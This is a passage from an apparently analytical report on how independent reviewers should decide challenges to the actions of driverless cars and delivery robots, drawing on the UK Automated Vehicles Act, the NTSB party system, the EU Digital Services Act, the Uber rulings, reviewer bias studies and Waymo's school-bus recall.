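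Audits of factory pollution provide good evidence that these arrangements matter. In Gujarat, India, factories normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their emissions. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment that changed this for a randomly selected group of factories. The researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories went on to pollute less. Because the researchers made all the changes together, the experiment can't separate their effects. It is also easier to measure pollution than to judge whether a robot left enough room on a sidewalk.

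### From a colleague to a court

| Reviewer | Cost per case | Speed | Expertise | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another employee | Lowest | Hours or days | High | Protects colleagues or the employer |
| Separate internal unit | Low | Days or weeks | High | Depends on managers for its budget and promotions |
| Outside dispute body | Moderate | Weeks or months | Varies | Needs repeat business, or can't enforce its findings |
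| Regulator | High | Months | Good, but stretched | Passes over individual cases, or defends its own earlier approval |
| No-blame investigator | Very high | One to two years | Very high | Takes few cases and orders no remedy |
| Court | Highest for the two sides | Years | Comes from hired experts | Most injured people never get there |

Another employee is good enough to review a complaint about a ten-second delay, but is a poor choice when someone has broken a clavicle, because the company may have to pay for the injury. A separate internal unit is somewhat better, particularly if it reports to the board and not to the manager who runs the fleet. An outside firm adds less independence than it seems to when the company chooses and pays it, as Cruise did after its taxi dragged a pedestrian.

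A regulator can compel a company to hand over data and can change how a whole fleet behaves. But an agency that approved a vehicle may be reluctant to find it unsafe, and may see an injured cyclist as a source of information rather than as someone owed a decision. Courts are the most independent of the six and can enforce their decisions, but they are slow. In the Benavides case against Tesla, the verdict came more than six years after the crash.

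Operators often propose a series of reviews that starts internally and moves to more independent bodies. This saves money because the cheaper early reviews settle the easy cases, but people drop out between stages. If an internal reviewer wrongly dismisses 1,000 people, and 30% of those who lose continue to each of three further stages, only 27 reach the last one. A very independent body at the final stage therefore does little for most people. For injuries, it seems better to start with an outside reviewer and keep internal review for complaints where a mistake would do the affected person little harm.

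### The planned UK system

The British government plans to separate punishment from accident investigation. Enforcement will fall to the in-use regulatory scheme, which will check that authorised self-driving vehicles keep driving safely and legally. The Department for Transport expects reports of incidents to come from operators and the police, and perhaps from cameras and public complaints. Under the scheme, regulators can demand documents and interviews, and can search a company's premises with a warrant. They can impose sanctions ranging from fines to withdrawing a vehicle's authorisation, and can order a company to put right harm to other road users. The department says that not every incident will justify an investigation, so a pedestrian could complain and never get a decision.

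Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, separate statutory inspectors will investigate incidents to find causes and safety lessons. They will not impose penalties, and establishing blame or liability is "no part" of their purpose. They can investigate near misses as well as crashes, require anyone to hand over information, and insist on interviewing a witness before the police do. Anyone who knowingly gives them false information in response to such a demand faces up to two years in prison. An inspector's report may include findings from which a reader could infer blame, but it may not give an opinion on blame, and its recommendations are not binding.

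What the department calls a data-sharing firewall will stop enforcers from requesting and obtaining the inspectors' evidence. The firewall is meant to encourage candour. A remote worker is more likely to admit that she answered a prompt from a car without watching the video if her statement can't lead to a penalty. The firewall doesn't necessarily protect the company, because enforcers can still demand the logs directly. Inspectors can use evidence that regulators have already collected, and the department wants them to do so to spare companies duplicate requests.

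Under this arrangement, an inspector may learn something important that the enforcers never find. The Act reduces this risk by letting inspectors publish safety information, which enforcers can then read. But the Act also makes it an offence for an inspector to disclose evidence without authority, and ministers will decide the exceptions in later regulations. Those regulations can also settle whether courts may hear the evidence. Until ministers write them, nobody knows whether an injured pedestrian will be able to use anything the inspectors collect.

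The inspectors' independence from ministers is less secure than their separation from the enforcers. The Secretary of State for Transport will appoint them as civil servants and set their terms. The same minister authorises vehicles and can sanction companies. An inspector who concludes that the government should never have authorised a car will embarrass the person who controls the inspector's job. The department says regulations will ensure that inspectors act independently of government. It points to Britain's air, marine and rail accident investigators, who already work as independent units inside the department. That record is reassuring, but a fixed term with limited grounds for removal would be easier to check than the department's assurance.

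### What is in force in Britain

Most of this system does not exist yet. According to the commencement notes for the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, only the Act's general provisions took effect when it passed in May 2024. The rules on permits for driverless passenger services came into force on 15 May 2026, except for a few provisions, including the civil sanctions that Digital Policy Alert lists for breaking the permit scheme. *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026), by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, describes the permits and their regulations as the Act's first significant operational components. At the end of July, the government had not yet responded to the evidence it had collected on enforcement and incident investigation. The law firm Slaughter and May reported that the government aimed to implement the whole Act by 2027.

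Even if their powers were in force, the inspectors could investigate only incidents that involve a vehicle authorised under the Act. The government can't authorise any vehicle until a statement of safety principles takes effect, and the minister Simon Lightwood (2026), in *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*, said that the statement would go to Parliament in 2027. Pilot taxi services, which Simmons & Simmons expected to carry their first passengers in 2026, therefore seem to fall outside the inspectors' powers. Someone hit by a pilot taxi would depend on the police, insurers and the courts.

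### The NTSB's party system

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) also investigates without assigning blame, but it gives companies a formal role in the inquiry as "parties," which help collect and check the facts. In the Austin school bus case, the parties are Waymo and the Austin Independent School District, according to the NTSB. The agency's *The Party System* explains that it needs this help because it has about 400 employees and handles some 2,500 accidents and incidents a year. Waymo's engineers already know how to read the company's logs. Training enough public investigators to read every company's logs would take years, and the next software release might make some of that training obsolete.

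The danger is that a company with a great deal to lose helps decide which facts investigators consider. If Waymo's staff steered investigators towards the remote agent's wrong answer and away from the wording of the question, the analysis could be honest and still miss the main cause. Nothing suggests that Waymo has done this. But Boeing, a party to the NTSB's inquiry into the 1996 crash of TWA Flight 800, withheld an important study of fuel vapour in the tanks of military 747s. It told the NTSB that it had no studies that would prove or disprove the theory that fuel vapour had exploded in the centre tank.

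The NTSB tries to use the parties' knowledge while limiting their influence. Its *Certification of Party Representative* allows a company to send only people with useful technical knowledge, and bars lawyers and anyone who represents claimants or insurers. The company's representatives may not withhold relevant information or, without permission, pass what they learn to colleagues outside the inquiry. The company may not comment publicly on the cause until the Board has adopted its final report. Each working group's notes record any objection that its members can't resolve, which lets a company dissent without letting it quietly remove a fact.

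Parties to an NTSB investigation stop taking part when the analysis begins. They can still propose findings, but these go into a public file that rivals and reporters can read. NTSB staff draft the report, and the agency's five members vote on the probable cause. The president nominates the members and the Senate confirms them for five-year terms (NTSB, 2024). This appointment process supports their independence, but unlike the vehicle safety regulator NHTSA, the NTSB has no enforcement powers (Education Week, 2026), so its members cannot order a remedy.

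The NTSB's main threat against a party to an investigation is expulsion, which is a weak penalty for a company that would rather speak freely. In 2018, Tesla made public statements about a fatal crash in which one of its cars was using Autopilot, while the NTSB was still investigating. Fortune (2018) reported that Tesla said it had withdrawn from the inquiry, but the NTSB said it had removed the company. Either way, Tesla was free to argue in public that the driver was at fault.

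The NTSB used a better penalty in 2024, after a Boeing executive gave reporters confidential details about a door plug that had blown out of an airliner. *Boeing Sanctioned for Sharing Non-Public Investigative Information With Media* (NTSB, 2024) announced the restrictions. Flying's *NTSB Sanctions Boeing for Sharing Door Plug Blow Out Investigative Details* explains that Boeing remained a party but lost access to the information the inquiry produced. Boeing kept its duties, and the NTSB reported the breach to the Department of Justice. Reviewers of robot collisions could do the same. An operator that misuses its place in a review should lose access to the reviewer's file but still have to answer questions.

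Salon (1999) reported that many considered the agency's reliance on potential defendants its glaring weakness, and that its chairman had commissioned a study from RAND, a research organisation. The resulting report, *Safety in the Skies* (Lebow, Sarsfield and colleagues, 2000), recommended strengthening the party process rather than abolishing it. That seems right for driverless cars, because a handful of companies have most of the expertise. It would also help to include a party whose interests differ from the operator's, such as the school district in Austin, which has its own grievance and its own evidence from external bus cameras that film passing vehicles.

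The ban on claimants' representatives is meant to keep lawsuits out of the inquiry, but it excludes people the company may have injured while the company itself takes part. The public file partly makes up for this because claimants can use its facts in court, although US law keeps the Board's own report out of damages suits. Britain's planned firewall could be stricter if ministers don't give injured people a way to get the facts.

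### Complaints about online platforms

The European Union's Digital Services Act sets out a two-stage procedure for contesting decisions very different from those of embodied AI systems. A person whose post a platform removes, or whose account it suspends, can complain to the platform and then go to an outside body. Article 20 requires the platform's own complaint system to be free and to stay open for at least six months after the decision. Qualified staff must supervise the answers to complaints, and the platform may not rely on automated means alone.

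Article 21 covers the outside bodies. A national regulator certifies each one for up to five years, after checking that it has the necessary expertise and is independent of platforms and users, including financially. The pay of the people who decide cases must not depend on the result. A body normally has 90 days to decide, or up to 180 in a very complex dispute. Users can choose any certified body that handles their kind of dispute. The platform must engage with that body in good faith, but the decision doesn't bind the platform.

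The funding rule keeps the system affordable for users, who pay nothing or a nominal fee. If a user wins, the platform pays the body's fees and the user's reasonable expenses. A user who loses doesn't have to reimburse the platform unless she clearly acted in bad faith. At launch, Appeals Centre Europe, a certified body based in Ireland, charged the platform €95 per case and the user €5, which it refunded if the user won. A grant from the trust behind Meta's Oversight Board paid for the launch. Outsiders should know about such links even if they don't affect any decision.

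Charging the platform whoever wins means that a review body's fee doesn't depend on its decision, but it also gives the body a reason to favor users. A body earns more when it gets more cases, and users choose where to take them, so a body known for siding with users will attract more business. For robots, a regulator could certify several bodies and assign each challenge to one of them at random, so that neither the operator nor the injured person could choose a reviewer likely to favor them.

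Appeals Centre Europe said in its first transparency report, published in 2025, that it had made more than 1,500 decisions and that over three-quarters had gone against the platform. An overturn rate is the share of decided challenges in which the reviewer finds the original action wrong. Outsiders can learn less from this one than it seems, partly because people tend to pursue strong cases, as with Medicare appeals. The figure also includes default decisions, in which the user wins because the platform failed to supply the disputed content. Published figures should separate these defaults from cases that a reviewer examined.

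The Act also makes platforms publish how often they carried out the outside bodies' decisions. This is an easy way to check the sixth part of independence, power over the outcome. Under a similar rule, a delivery company that ignored half of its reviewer's findings would at least have to disclose that.

### The Uber rulings

An operator can also put a reviewer at the right point in the process but give them no real work to do. Uber's software flagged drivers for suspected fraud, and the company then closed their accounts. Several drivers went to court in Amsterdam, arguing that their dismissal was in effect automated. Uber replied that specialist staff examined the flags and that two of these specialists had to agree before it closed an account. In March 2021, the District Court accepted Uber's description of the process and rejected the drivers' argument.

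The Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed in April 2023, finding that the human involvement had been little more than symbolic and that the decisions therefore counted as automated under Article 22 of the GDPR. Uber had not shown what qualifications or knowledge its reviewers had, and it had not talked to the drivers personally before dismissing them. The Dutch data protection authority's 2026 fine concerned broadly the same failing.

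The two courts differed mainly over how much a company must prove. The District Court accepted a description of the review process, whereas the Court of Appeal looked for evidence that reviewers had actually weighed each case. The Court of Appeal's approach suits robots better. An operator that claims a human reviewed a collision should be able to show what the reviewer opened, for how long, what they knew about the robot, and whether they had ever overruled the software. The ruling was about whether a decision was automated, not who should decide a challenge, but symbolic review fails both tests because the reviewer hasn't actually weighed the case.

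### How an independent reviewer gets steered

A reviewer with a secure job, full access and real power can still end up repeating the operator's view. One cause is anchoring, the tendency of a judgment to stay close to the first number or claim a person hears. In *Playing Dice with Criminal Sentences* (2006), Englich, Mussweiler and Strack gave German legal professionals a shoplifting case and had them roll dice to set the prosecutor's demand in months, so the participants knew the number meant nothing. The researchers had loaded the dice to total 3 or 9. People who rolled a 3 proposed an average sentence of 5.3 months, and people who rolled a 9 proposed 7.8.

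A misleading story can sway a reviewer more than a number can. Dror, Charlton and Péron (2006), in *Contextual Information Renders Experts Vulnerable to Making Erroneous Identifications*, gave each of five fingerprint experts a pair of prints that the same expert had declared a match about five years earlier. They told the experts that the FBI had wrongly matched the pair in a famous terrorism case. Three now said that the prints did not match, one could not decide, and one kept the original answer. Five people is a very small sample, though all were experienced and the study compared their answers with their own past work.

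Suggestions from a machine influence reviewers in a similar way. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists assessed breast scans alongside a suggested category that supposedly came from an AI system. The effect was smaller among the most experienced radiologists but still large. They chose the right category 82% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 46% when it was wrong, while the least experienced group fell from 80% to 20%.

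None of these people was reviewing a robot collision, and anchoring is probably weaker when the evidence is a clear video of a robot rolling backwards into someone than when it is a blurred fingerprint. But many disputes are less clear, and an operator's report usually opens with a confident explanation.

The operator's tools can also bias a reviewer in less obvious ways. A typical replay program might draw a coloured box around every object the robot detected. If the robot missed a mobility scooter, the scooter has no box, and a reviewer following the boxes may miss it too. The program might also open at the moment of impact, even though the important mistake happened four seconds earlier. Independent replay software that starts with plain footage would avoid both problems.

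A reviewer with a heavy caseload has little choice but to trust the summary. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the US health insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed how the article portrayed its process. For a robot collision, a reviewer who must watch three camera views of a two-minute event needs six minutes for the video alone. If her target is 80 cases in an eight-hour day, she has six minutes per case, which leaves no time to read anything.

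Repeat business may bias reviewers towards operators, because an operator may send a dispute body hundreds of cases, while an injured pedestrian will probably bring only one. In *An Empirical Study of Employment Arbitration*, Colvin (2011) found that US workers won about 23% of cases when the arbitrator was new to the employer, and about 12% when the arbitrator had already decided a case involving that employer. Favouritism could explain the gap, but employers that use arbitration often may also settle the claims they expect to lose, or may have become better at defending themselves. Assigning reviewers at random would remove the suspicion of favouritism without anyone having to prove what caused the gap.

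### Recording a view before reading the explanation

Forensic scientists developed a defence against anchoring called linear sequential unmasking. An examiner studies the mark from the crime scene and writes down its features before seeing the suspect's fingerprint. She can't then find features in the mark merely because the suspect's print has them. The same idea would work for a challenge to a robot's action:

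1. A clerk who won't decide the case prepares the raw footage, the time and place, and a few neutral questions, such as "Did the robot touch anyone?" and "How wide was the gap beside it?"
2. The reviewer answers the questions, writes a provisional finding, and says how sure she is. The system locks this version with a timestamp.
3. She then reads the challenger's account and the operator's account, in an order that varies at random from case to case.
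4. She opens the software's object list, its predictions and any explanation it has produced.
5. She makes a final finding. If it differs from the first, she names the piece of evidence that changed her mind.
6. Both versions stay in the file, and the challenger can read them.

A reviewer who writes down that she saw a man on a mobility scooter before she reads the object list will notice if the list has a parked bicycle in his place. If she reads the list first, she might glance at a dark shape in the video and accept that it is a bicycle. She also has to write down what she saw before reading the challenger's account, because a vivid description of being rammed would also bias her.

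Blind first review may make reviewers defer less to the AI but hold more firmly to their own first opinion. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists to interpret X-rays with help from an AI system. Those who had to record a provisional answer before seeing the AI's advice were less likely to agree with the AI, whether or not it was right. They were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it.

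That trade is probably worth making in a challenge. The operator's view already has a strong advantage, and a reviewer who is too attached to her own reading of the footage at least makes different errors from the software's. Her stubbornness still needs a remedy, such as having a second reviewer examine the case from the beginning, without seeing her answer, when she keeps a first finding that conflicts with the software's record.

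The raw output of a laser scanner is a list of numbers, which nobody can interpret directly, so the clerk has to supply an image of the measured points, with the robot's labels switched off. At night that image may be the best evidence available. If the procedure adds 15 minutes for a reviewer who costs $60 an hour, each case costs $15 more, so it makes sense to reserve the procedure for injuries and other serious complaints.

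### Tests for an auditor

An auditor can check whether these measures work without knowing the reviewers' motives. The most useful test is a second review of a random sample of cases, including plenty in which the reviewer cleared the operator, since the people who lost may never complain again. Suppose an operator's reviewer cleared 1,000 actions last year. The auditor draws 100 of them at random, has new reviewers decide them without seeing the first result, and sends any disagreement to a third person. If 8 of the 100 clearances are wrong, the best estimate is 80 wrong clearances in the year, with a 95% interval of roughly 40 to 150. That range is wide, but it is enough to distinguish a sound reviewer from one who clears almost everything.

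If cases are assigned randomly, an auditor can also compare how often each reviewer finds against the operator. If the average is 30% and each reviewer decides 100 cases, chance alone should leave about 95% of reviewers between 21% and 39%. A reviewer at 12% may be biased, or may be the only one applying the rules correctly, so the auditor should have others re-examine her cases. It is more worrying if reviewers with low rates are consistently more likely to have their contracts renewed. An auditor can detect that only by comparing reviewers' rates with their reappointments over several years.

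The auditor can also measure anchoring directly, using closed cases so that the test doesn't disadvantage anyone with an open challenge. Half of a group of reviewers follow the blind procedure, and the others read the operator's explanation first. Suppose each half makes 300 decisions, and the blind reviewers find fault in 30% of them while the others find fault in 20%. The difference is 10 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 3 to 17 if the decisions are independent, so reading the explanation first clearly affects the decisions. If the cases have known answers, the auditor can also tell whether it makes the decisions more or less accurate, which matters because a good explanation should change some reviewers' minds.

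Other checks need no statistics. The auditor can pick an old case at random, ask the reviewer for its raw record, and time how long the reviewer takes to get it without the operator's help. The auditor can also check viewing logs to see whether reviewers opened the footage. A list of findings against the operator, with the date each took effect, shows whether the reviewer has real power.

If the operator chooses the auditor and can replace her next year, she has the same conflict of interest as the reviewers. The Gujarat experiment suggests that a regulator could avoid this by collecting a small levy from every operator, paying auditors a fixed fee from that fund, and assigning them at random.

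## Deciding the challenge, ordering a remedy and checking the fix

By the time an independent reviewer receives a case, the operator has usually investigated the incident and concluded that its machine behaved properly. The reviewer can decide the challenge afresh or ask only whether the operator's conclusion was reasonable. That choice will determine the outcome of many close cases.

### A fresh decision or deference to the operator

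A reviewer who defers lets the operator's conclusion stand unless it is clearly wrong, even if she would have decided differently. Appeal courts often treat a trial judge's findings of fact this way, because the trial judge heard the witnesses. An operator can argue for similar deference because its engineers know the software far better than an outsider does. But unlike a trial judge, the operator has a stake in the outcome, since it may have to pay.

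Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 70% chance that a robot acted wrongly. She would uphold the challenge if she decided the case afresh, but dismiss it if deference to the operator required her to be 80% sure, even though she believes the injured person is probably right. Deference in effect raises the burden of proof, which favours whoever wrote the conclusion under review.

The reviewer should decide for herself what happened and whether it was acceptable, but she should give the operator's expertise more weight when choosing a remedy. If she finds that robots are reversing into people, she can order the operator to stop this and let its engineers choose between better rear detection and a wider safety margin.

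### The burden of proof when data are missing

It is reasonable to ask the challenger to show that the action was more likely wrong than not, provided the record is complete. If the operator has lost the record, however, applying this rule lets the operator benefit from the loss.

Suppose 30% of challenged actions were wrong. An operator loses the footage in 10% of those cases, but in only 2% of the cases where its robot behaved well. When footage is missing, the chance that the action was wrong is

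0.3 × 0.10 / (0.3 × 0.10 + 0.7 × 0.02) = 68%.

The challenger should then win even without other evidence. If losses had nothing to do with fault, the chance would stay at 30% and the gap would prove nothing. A reviewer seldom knows which of these is true, but the operator can usually find out why its data disappeared. The gap should therefore count against the operator unless it shows that it took proper care.

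This could encourage people to invent collisions with any robot whose recorder failed, so someone who claims an injury should also have to provide medical evidence.

Counting missing evidence against the operator can justify compensation, but it doesn't show what needs repair. If the rear camera's footage is gone, nobody may ever learn whether the camera, the software or a remote worker caused the robot to reverse. The reviewer can then order better recording and perhaps a limit on reversing, but not a specific software change. How certain the reviewer must be should also depend on the remedy. Briefly restricting a fleet can be worthwhile when a fault is only 10% likely, but a fine is a punishment and should require more than a bare probability.

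### Careful human, operator's rules or best available system

The reviewer also needs a standard for judging the action. In Austin, five other cars passed the same stopped school bus as the Waymo. The Waymo did nothing unusual compared with the other drivers on that street, but a careful driver would have stopped.

The British government's consultation *Automated vehicles* (2026) proposes a standard under which self-driving vehicles must be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. The standard is in a draft statement of safety principles, which ministers must consider when they decide whether a vehicle may drive itself on public roads. The Law Commissions had earlier put forward two alternatives, that a vehicle be as safe as a driver who does not cause an accident through their own fault, or that it be safer overall than the average driver.

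The government argues that a careful and competent driver is better than the average one, because the average includes drunk and distracted drivers. It decided against a higher standard partly because nobody has defined one that regulators could measure, and partly because extra requirements might delay vehicles that would save lives. Some respondents to an earlier call for evidence thought the proposed standard too low for machines that never get tired. Their objection is reasonable where the machine has an obvious advantage. For example, a careful driver may be excused for missing a cyclist in a blind spot, but the same failure is much harder to excuse in a car with cameras on every side.

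In government workshops, members of the public found "careful and competent" somewhat ambiguous and tended to explain it by describing behaviour rather than citing crash statistics. The draft takes the same approach, with ten principles that include responding to hazards proactively, behaving predictably, interacting safely with vulnerable road users, and avoiding a disproportionate increase in risk to any group.

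The draft sets no numerical target, mainly because Britain will for some time have too few self-driving vehicles to measure performance against one reliably. A target would also be of little use to a reviewer judging a single decision. For example, the consultation cites Waymo's claim that its cars have 92% fewer pedestrian injury crashes than human drivers, but that figure can't show whether a particular car should have slowed down beside a queue of parked vehicles.

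The principles are meant for approving vehicles, but the government suggests they could also help it judge a collision after deployment and choose a sanction. A reviewer would need a more concrete standard. According to the consultation, the Dutch vehicle authority defines a careful and competent driver as someone proficient enough to enter training as a driving examiner. A reviewer could show the footage to several examiners, stop it before the collision, and ask what they would do next.

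The operator's own rules are a simpler standard. If a company requires its robots to stay at least a metre from wheelchairs and a robot passes one at 40 centimetres, the breach is strong evidence of fault. Compliance is a weak defence, though, because the company wrote the rule and can loosen it.

Comparison with the best available system has the opposite problem. If one company's cars can detect a child's feet under a parked van, every other company might be at fault the next day for lacking that ability. This comparison is more useful for choosing a remedy, because a rival's success shows that a repair is feasible. For compensation, the best minimum standard seems to be what a careful human would do, adjusted for what the machine's sensors can do. This standard can be adapted to other machines by asking how a careful person would pull a cart of the same size along a sidewalk, or how a careful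 surgeon would make the same cut.

### What the machine could have sensed at the time

People who know how an event ended tend to overestimate how predictable it was. Contest procedures make this hindsight bias worse because reviewers mostly see actions that ended badly.

Suppose a robot crosses a driveway only when it estimates a 99.5% chance that the way is clear. If that estimate is accurate, 5 in 1,000 crossings will still meet a car or a person. Those five may lead to challenges, and the reviewer will see footage of somebody the robot apparently should have expected, but won't see the other 995 crossings.

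The reviewer can correct for hindsight by asking for the log of every crossing made at that estimate. If about 5 in 1,000 went wrong, the estimate was sound, and only the threshold is open to challenge. If 40 in 1,000 did, the software underestimated the risk. Hindsight can also make a bad action look acceptable, as when a car passes a school bus without hitting anyone, even though it took the same risk as a car that hits a child.

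Reviewers should judge an action by what the machine could have sensed, which may be more than its software detected. An operator can't excuse an action by citing a list of detected objects that the machine's own camera footage contradicts. If a robot with no rear camera reversed into someone, its software could not have detected the person, so the fault lies in the earlier decision to let the robot reverse without a rear camera.

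The car that hit a 9-year-old girl in Santa Monica may have been unable to see her while other vehicles hid her. But NHTSA records that the collision happened within two blocks of an elementary school during drop-off hours, with other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. A reviewer should ask whether 17 mph suited that scene before the girl appeared. With hard braking on a dry road, a car needs about 4 metres to stop from 17 mph and about 1.4 metres from 10 mph, plus the distance it travels before the brakes act.

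An operator can also be at fault for keeping cars in service after learning from earlier incidents that their software makes a certain mistake, even if each car performed as well as its software allowed.

### Matching the remedy to the finding

The sanctions in the UK's Automated Vehicles Act correspond fairly well to what a reviewer might find. According to the Department for Transport, regulators will be able to use them when a company breaks its regulatory or licensing requirements, or when a vehicle commits a traffic infraction or no longer drives safely and legally. The powers are not yet in force.

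| Finding | Suitable remedy | Closest UK sanction |
|---|---|---|
| The action was sound, but the person was never told why it happened | Explanation | None |
| A wrong action injured someone or cost them money | Explanation and compensation | Redress notice |
| The software is likely to repeat the error | Software change by a set date | Compliance notice |
| The error arises only in certain places or conditions | Limit on roads, hours or weather | Variation of the authorisation or licence |
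| The danger is serious and no narrower limit would contain it | Suspension | Suspension of the authorisation or licence |
| The operator broke a duty, such as keeping records | Fine | Monetary penalty |

A compliance notice governs a company's future conduct, while a redress notice requires the company to put right harm it has already caused. A fine alone does neither and doesn't compensate the injured person. One collision may justify all three. The main weakness for an injured pedestrian is that the regulator decides whether to issue a redress notice, so she may still need to sue.

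Compensation doesn't have to depend on fault. A robot might behave as well as anyone could expect and still break a bystander's wrist. The operator gains from putting the robot on the sidewalk and the bystander never agreed to the risk, so a city could require operators to pay for injuries as a condition of the permit. The reviewer could then order payment without ruling that the robot acted wrongly, which would also make operators less defensive about explaining what it did.

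Operating limits are useful while engineers work on a permanent repair. In April 2026, Waymo responded to a flaw in how its cars handled flooded roads by tightening their weather limits and updating their maps. NHTSA acknowledged this as an interim remedy but required an amended report describing the final one. Without such a requirement, a temporary limit can end up being the only remedy.

A suspension needs a condition for ending it. When the California DMV suspended Cruise's permits, its *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) said there was "no set time for a suspension". An open-ended suspension is sensible while the cause is unknown. Once investigators know the cause, the order should specify what evidence would let the vehicles return.

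### One upheld challenge and a whole fleet

If a robot knocks someone over because its software misread a walking frame, every robot with that software may do the same, whereas a tired courier's mistake is little evidence about other couriers. Suppose the error happens once in 10,000 encounters with walking frames, and each of 500 robots has five such encounters a day. The fleet would then make the error about once every four days, although each robot would average more than five years between errors.

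A reviewer who upholds a challenge should require the operator to search the fleet's records for similar events, and should reopen earlier challenges that the new finding casts doubt on. If the cause was a loose camera, a wrong local map or a remote worker's answer, the finding doesn't automatically apply to the rest of the fleet. Other machines may have the same problem, but the operator has to check for it separately.

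On 22 September 2025 in Atlanta, a Waymo approached a stopped school bus from a side street and initially stopped. It then drove round the front of the bus, near children who were getting off, and along the other side past the extended stop arm. After a single news report of the incident, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of an estimated 2,000 vehicles on 17 October (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, so the agency thought it highly likely that similar incidents had happened before.

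### Waymo's school bus recall

Waymo gave its explanation that December in a recall report, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars had a feature meant to keep them out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, the software could classify a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car would drive on to get out of the way.

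Waymo's engineers identified this behaviour in October. On 30 October a company safety committee decided to send out a correction ahead of the normal release schedule, and the company installed it on all affected cars between 5 and 17 November. Waymo knew of 12 citations related to the behaviour, the last from 14 November, and no collisions. On 2 December its safety board decided to conduct a recall after looking at information that included how often human drivers illegally pass school buses. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, all of which Waymo had already updated, so the report set out no further work.

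CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school-bus passings in Texas* reported that Austin's school district had recorded another violation on 1 December, two weeks after the correction was complete. The district wrote that the updates were "clearly not working as intended", according to GovTech. In one incident, a car drove on while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that Waymo said it believed its fixes were sufficient. The district had counted 19 violations around the time of the recall and 23 by late January, according to Education Week.

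On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006 into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. A recall query examines whether an earlier recall solved the problem. According to the agency's opening document, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), "a majority" of the incidents identified in the earlier evaluation happened after 17 November 2025. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) adds that NHTSA will assess whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements around school buses and had "received no citations since March".

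A majority of incidents occurring after the fix does not by itself prove that the fix failed. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before the correction was complete, while the period since then includes roughly 35 weeks of school. If there had been 20 incidents before the fix and 30 after, the weekly rate would have fallen by about 60%. NHTSA has kept its total counts confidential, so outsiders can't calculate the actual rates. The most important missing figure is how many times each car encountered a stopped school bus, which NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) told Waymo to state.

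Waymo's reply has a similar weakness, because a citation requires someone to see or record the violation and then act on it. Schools were also closed for much of the summer. The first known event in Waymo's recall report did not lead to a citation. Seven months without a citation is encouraging, but the number of illegal passes per thousand encounters would be much better evidence.

The later incidents may also have had different causes. Waymo's correction stopped its cars from prioritizing getting out of the way over waiting. The January incident in Austin followed a wrong answer from a remote agent, which that correction would not necessarily prevent. Both errors are equally dangerous to a child stepping off the bus, so an order should name the outcome, such as "remain stopped until the bus retracts its stop arm", so that an operator can't comply by removing only one cause.

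### Testing whether a fix holds

Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes again after each of two attempts to correct the problem. After six cars drove past closure signs into Phoenix construction zones in April 2026, the company restricted freeway driving until it had made operational changes. On 18 May, seven more entered active construction lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, updated the software and began returning to freeways on 25 June, according to NHTSA. Rivers reports that eight closed-lane incidents followed between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. A California restriction on Waymo's freeway driving took effect two days later. In *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, Paoletto (2026) reports that the state cited recurring incursions despite earlier corrective actions.

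California's restriction will stay in place until the company corrects the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. A pass mark set in advance would make it easier to tell whether the company has done so.

Such a test can start by replaying the original incident on the new software, and then vary the light, the distances and the people involved. It also needs results from the street, because engineers may not think of the variation that matters. If a failure happens with probability r in each encounter, the chance of seeing none in n encounters is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

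n ≈ 3 / r.

If cars used to fail in 1 of every 500 encounters, 1,500 encounters without a failure after a fix would show with 95% confidence only that the rate is now below 1 in 500. Showing a tenfold improvement would take 15,000 encounters without a failure. A large fleet could reach that number quickly, but someone other than the operator should check the count, ideally against an outside source such as the cameras on Austin's school buses.

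### Why the overturn rate is not the error rate

Errors can be fixed or compensated only if somebody finds them. The share of challenged decisions that reviewers overturn, whether it is half or hardly any, doesn't measure how often an operator's machines are wrong.

Suppose a fleet makes 100,000 decisions in a month, counting each encounter with a pedestrian as one decision. People challenge 60, and reviewers overturn 30. The overturn rate is 50%, but nobody has examined the other 99,940 decisions. An auditor draws 1,000 of those at random and finds that 5, or 0.5%, were wrong. If that rate holds for all the unchallenged decisions, about 500 of them were wrong.

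The total is then about 530 errors, or roughly 0.5% of decisions. Challenges uncovered 30 of them, about 6%. This estimate is rough because the auditor found only five errors. The 95% interval for the error rate among unchallenged decisions is about 0.2% to 1.2%, or between 200 and 1,200 unseen errors. Challenges therefore uncovered between about 2% and 13% of all errors.

The overturn rate can fall when the procedure improves. For example, an operator might receive 60 challenges, with reviewers overturning 30 of the decisions. If the operator then puts a phone number on every robot, people might file 600 challenges and reviewers might overturn 120. The overturn rate drops from 50% to 20%, but reviewers find four times as many errors. A regulator that rewarded low overturn rates would reward this operator for the wrong reason, and one that punished them would discourage operators from posting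 the number.

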